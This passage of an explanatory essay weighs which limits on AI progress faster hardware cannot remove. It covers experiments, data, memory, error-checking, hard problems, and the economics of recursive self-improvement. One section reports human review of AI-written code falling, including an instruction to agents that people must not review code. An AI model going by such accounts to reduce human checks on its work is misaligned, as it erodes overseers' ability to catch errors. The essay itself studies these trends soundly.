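### What the extra steps depended on

Better memory alone does not explain Astra's success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, even with its reasoning kept and old material summarised. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the private games, which are harder. The rest of the difference must come mainly from how OpenAI built and trained the models.

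A model that reasoned well about one kind of puzzle did not always reason well about another. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models work best in fields that their training covered well and where exact feedback is available.

Extra steps helped these systems when developers had trained them to use those steps well. Unlike the accelerated dog, a reasoning model has learned from many checked attempts which steps tend to lead to the right answer. That training was the new element in 2024. Models without it still did poorly on the original ARC puzzles in March 2026, although they were far larger than GPT-3 and ran on much faster machines.

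## Parts of cognition that faster hardware does not speed up

Even a model that uses every extra step well sometimes has to wait, for example for the result of an experiment. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked on a similar problem inside computers. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors would bring limited gains, because some parts of a calculation, such as managing its data, are hard to divide among them. The formula that now carries his name, Amdahl's law, applies to any job with a part that gets faster and a part that doesn't:

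$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting. If the team thinks a thousand times faster, the thinking takes about two hours and the project about ten days, which is 9.9 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 10 times faster. Halving the wait would then nearly double the project's speed, a far larger gain than a better computer could provide.

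The formula assumes that the project stays the same. The team could instead spend the full 90 days thinking and do a thousand times as much thinking. This is worthwhile if more thinking improves the result, as in chess, but not if the team mainly needs a measurement that takes ten days.

### Waiting for experiments

Kelly, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions, also coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045. Some enthusiasts expected such a machine to solve protein folding within hours and have working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly thought not much would happen the next day, because scientists have to experiment on living cells to learn how they age, and faster thinking does not speed up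 a cell's metabolism.

Kelly expected scientists to simulate cells on computers, but pointed out that they would still have to wait for tests on real cells to check each simulation. Once a simulation has passed those tests, though, researchers can use it to answer many similar questions without waiting again.

Researchers can also run experiments in parallel. If a drug trial takes five years, testing 100 drugs one after another takes 500 years, but testing them all at the same time takes five. Parallel trials need more patients and money, and they don't help when the design of one trial depends on the result of the one before.

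Better-chosen experiments can save even more time. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease and each test takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time could take 19 years. If a single test can show whether the cause is in a chosen half of the remaining genes, ten tests are enough. A more intelligent researcher might find that design, but each test would still take a week.

Kelly's argument is weakest in fields where experiments run on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude repeatedly rewrites and times code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Kelly's argument is stronger in medicine. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what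 a drug does over decades of use".

### Facts that nobody has recorded

Two theories may agree with every observation made so far and disagree only about one that nobody has made. A reasoner can prefer the simpler theory but cannot confirm it without that observation. Kelly says that particle physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. This slightly overstates the point, because physicists worked out in 1964 that a particle now called the Higgs boson might exist. However, they had to wait until 2012 for a collider to detect it.

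Existing records can also contain connections that no one has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually thick blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported him. A machine that reads every paper could find many such connections, but doctors would still have to test them.

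Protein folding shows that a new method can get a great deal from old records. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over about five decades, and it has since predicted more than 200 million others. For many proteins, the prediction saves months of laboratory work. Kelly was too pessimistic about this problem, but right that solving it depended on a great many experiments. When there are few records, as there were for some of the cancer patients whom Watson's trainers discussed, neither a faster machine nor a better method can supply the missing evidence.

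### Learning from few examples

Researchers commonly estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. The language model Chinchilla was trained on roughly 10,000 times as much text. Faster chips shorten training, but they don't reduce the amount of text the same training program needs.

Recent scores on the ARC puzzles and games show that trained neural networks can learn a new task from a handful of examples, which critics used to say they could not do. But these networks learn quickly only after training on an enormous number of other examples, probably including similar puzzles, so by Chollet's definition they may still be much less intelligent than people.

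Some researchers have also tried to reduce the earlier training. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues trained a network with 27 million parameters on about 1,000 puzzles and no text. It solved 32 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o, a far larger model. It did so partly by revising its answers repeatedly and partly by training on many altered copies of each puzzle. The method works only on narrow kinds of puzzle, but it shows that a new program can reduce the need for data, which a faster chip cannot do.

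### Keeping what a model learns

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use the text it is given, but it loses anything it learned from that text once the text is removed. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and running them faster would not have raised their scores.

Some AI systems can now remember things between sessions, because developers have added software that saves notes for the model to read later. Notes work well for facts and plans but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and the model has to reread the notes each time.

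Developers can also update the model's parameters, but the same parameters store many different things, so training on new material can damage what the model learned earlier. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study material from a passage and then adjust its own parameters to fit that material. Without seeing the passage again, the model correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about it, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

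Retraining a model on the old and new material together is inelegant, but it avoids much of the forgetting. If cheaper compute cut a training run from three months to a day, developers could update the model every night. But the model would still learn nothing during the day, and developers would have to decide which of its experiences to keep.

### Judging errors and choosing problems

A model that cannot detect its mistakes may use extra time to produce arguments for them. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help, and that their accuracy often fell when they tried. This finding is now largely out of date, because reasoning models often detect an error and go back.

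A 2025 experiment by Ken Tsui suggests why the earlier models failed. He placed the same mistakes in a user's message and in a model's own answer. The 14 models he tested often corrected the user's mistakes but not their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference, so the models could evidently find their errors but usually didn't without a prompt. Tsui thought this was because human-written examples rarely show people correcting their own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for correcting its own.

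Models also need to recognise which questions they are likely to get wrong. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older one got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one got 22 per cent right and only 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. It didn't get more questions right, so the improvement came from better judgement about when to answer.

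Choosing what to do next in a research project is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent. The first result therefore shows that newer models are getting better at avoiding bad directions, but it does not show that they have better judgement than researchers.

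Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest expected scores. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

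Anthropic says that people are still better than models at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. It suggests that this "research taste" may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. That is plausible, given how many other claims about what models can't do have turned out to be wrong. But training a model to have research taste will be slower than training it to write code, because a program can test code in seconds, while it may take years to find out whether a research problem was worth choosing.

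### Undecidable, exponential and chaotic problems

Some problems are unsolvable on any computer, however fast. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

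Other problems have a solution that takes too long to find, and Walsh says some of these will outgrow even exponential gains in speed. For example, a program might try every order in which a driver could visit 20 towns. Adding one more town multiplies the work by 21. Even if computers doubled in speed every year, it would take more than four years before they could handle the extra town in the same time.

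Walsh also gives the best reply, that these limits mostly concern the worst case. In practice, AI programs use heuristics, rules of thumb that often work. By 2006 researchers had found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, without trying every order. But Walsh adds that heuristics have limits too. In a satisfiability problem whose clauses each contain three different variables, random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing even slightly more is, in the worst case, as hard as satisfiability itself.

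In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows until the forecast is useless. A simple example is repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). On average, an error in x doubles at each step. If the starting value is accurate to one part in ten billion, the forecast fails after about 33 steps. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds only ten steps.

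Weather behaves similarly. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in the starting conditions tenfold would extend day-to-day forecasts by up to five days, and that such forecasts have a limit of about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful results beyond 30 days from GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind had trained on past data, but they adjusted the starting conditions using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster cannot do. Their result suggests that the two-week limit may be less firm than it seemed, but a forecaster would need extremely accurate measurements to benefit.

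None of these limits prevents a machine from being more intelligent than a person, because people face them too. A machine may also be able to control a system without predicting it far ahead, as a driver steers through gusts of wind by constantly correcting. The limits are a better argument against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out everything in advance.

The table separates what happens when the same program runs faster from what more training or a new method has changed.

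| Difficulty | Same program on a faster machine | More training or a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for experiments | Shortens only the thinking | Predictions replace some experiments |
| Unrecorded facts | Searches existing records sooner | Finds more patterns in the records |
| Learning from few examples | Needs as many examples as before | Trained models learn many tasks from a few |
| Keeping what it learns | Parameters stay fixed | Saved notes help; parameter updates cause some forgetting |
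| Judging its own errors | Makes the same misjudgements sooner | Models correct more errors and guess less |
| Choosing problems | No direct gain | Models suggest better next steps, but people still set most goals |
| Undecidable problems | Still unsolvable in general | Still unsolvable in general |
| Exponentially hard problems | Handles slightly larger ones | Heuristics solve many practical cases |
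| Chaotic systems | Little extra foresight | Somewhat longer forecasts |

### Human review of AI-written code

Software companies now provide a real example of Amdahl's law. Programmers propose each change to a program in a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the company adopts the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year.

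At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Their main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a rise to 1.46 times the earlier output, because it compares developers with colleagues in the same month. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI programming tool, rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so the researchers consider their results an upper bound for the industry.

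The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the work to AI reviewers rather than let a growing queue delay everyone. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

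The study is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they did not seem to need more bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, so the study cannot show whether getting round the bottleneck with less human attention will matter later.

Evidence suggests that other companies have this problem too. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck there, and that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. It also quotes one company's instruction to its AI agents that people must not review the code.

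*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the code. The clearest fall in human review was among "fleet operators", who seem to be people running many AI agents at once. The share of their work that people reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

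### Whether AI research sustains its own acceleration

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how strongly better AI systems speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

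Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. The return is therefore about 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 points for each factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e).
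3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The first two quantities multiply to 6.5, so each extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent needed. On these figures, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of 5 to 6 per cent, and each later gain would be smaller still.

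The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they expect the effect to grow as models become more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's contributors said they found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

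Fast progress would not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts a model from epidemiology, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with how quickly research gets harder. Progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, for instance because companies are buying more chips, and it can start to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

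### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so even a very clever automated researcher would need compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

How much this limits progress depends on how much thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as many automated researchers but no more compute for experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, progress doesn't speed up. If thinking can partly replace experiments, so that research output is the square root of the product of researchers and compute, progress becomes ten times faster.

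Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used records of staff and computing costs at leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute. They found that researchers could easily replace it in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies could run their own trials by giving teams different amounts of staff and compute.

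Amdahl's law may also apply to the improvements. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one. Making that part a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until somebody improved the other part. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, making better use of the chip can at most double the program's speed.

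A shortage of experimental compute would make a runaway acceleration less likely, but it would support the inducement version of the claim. If researchers have more good ideas than they have compute to test, cheaper chips let them find working programs sooner, so hardware growth has a large influence on when those programs are found. The support is weaker if the shortage is of data, good judgement or people to check the results, because cheaper chips would not relieve it. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue, which is consistent with either kind of shortage.
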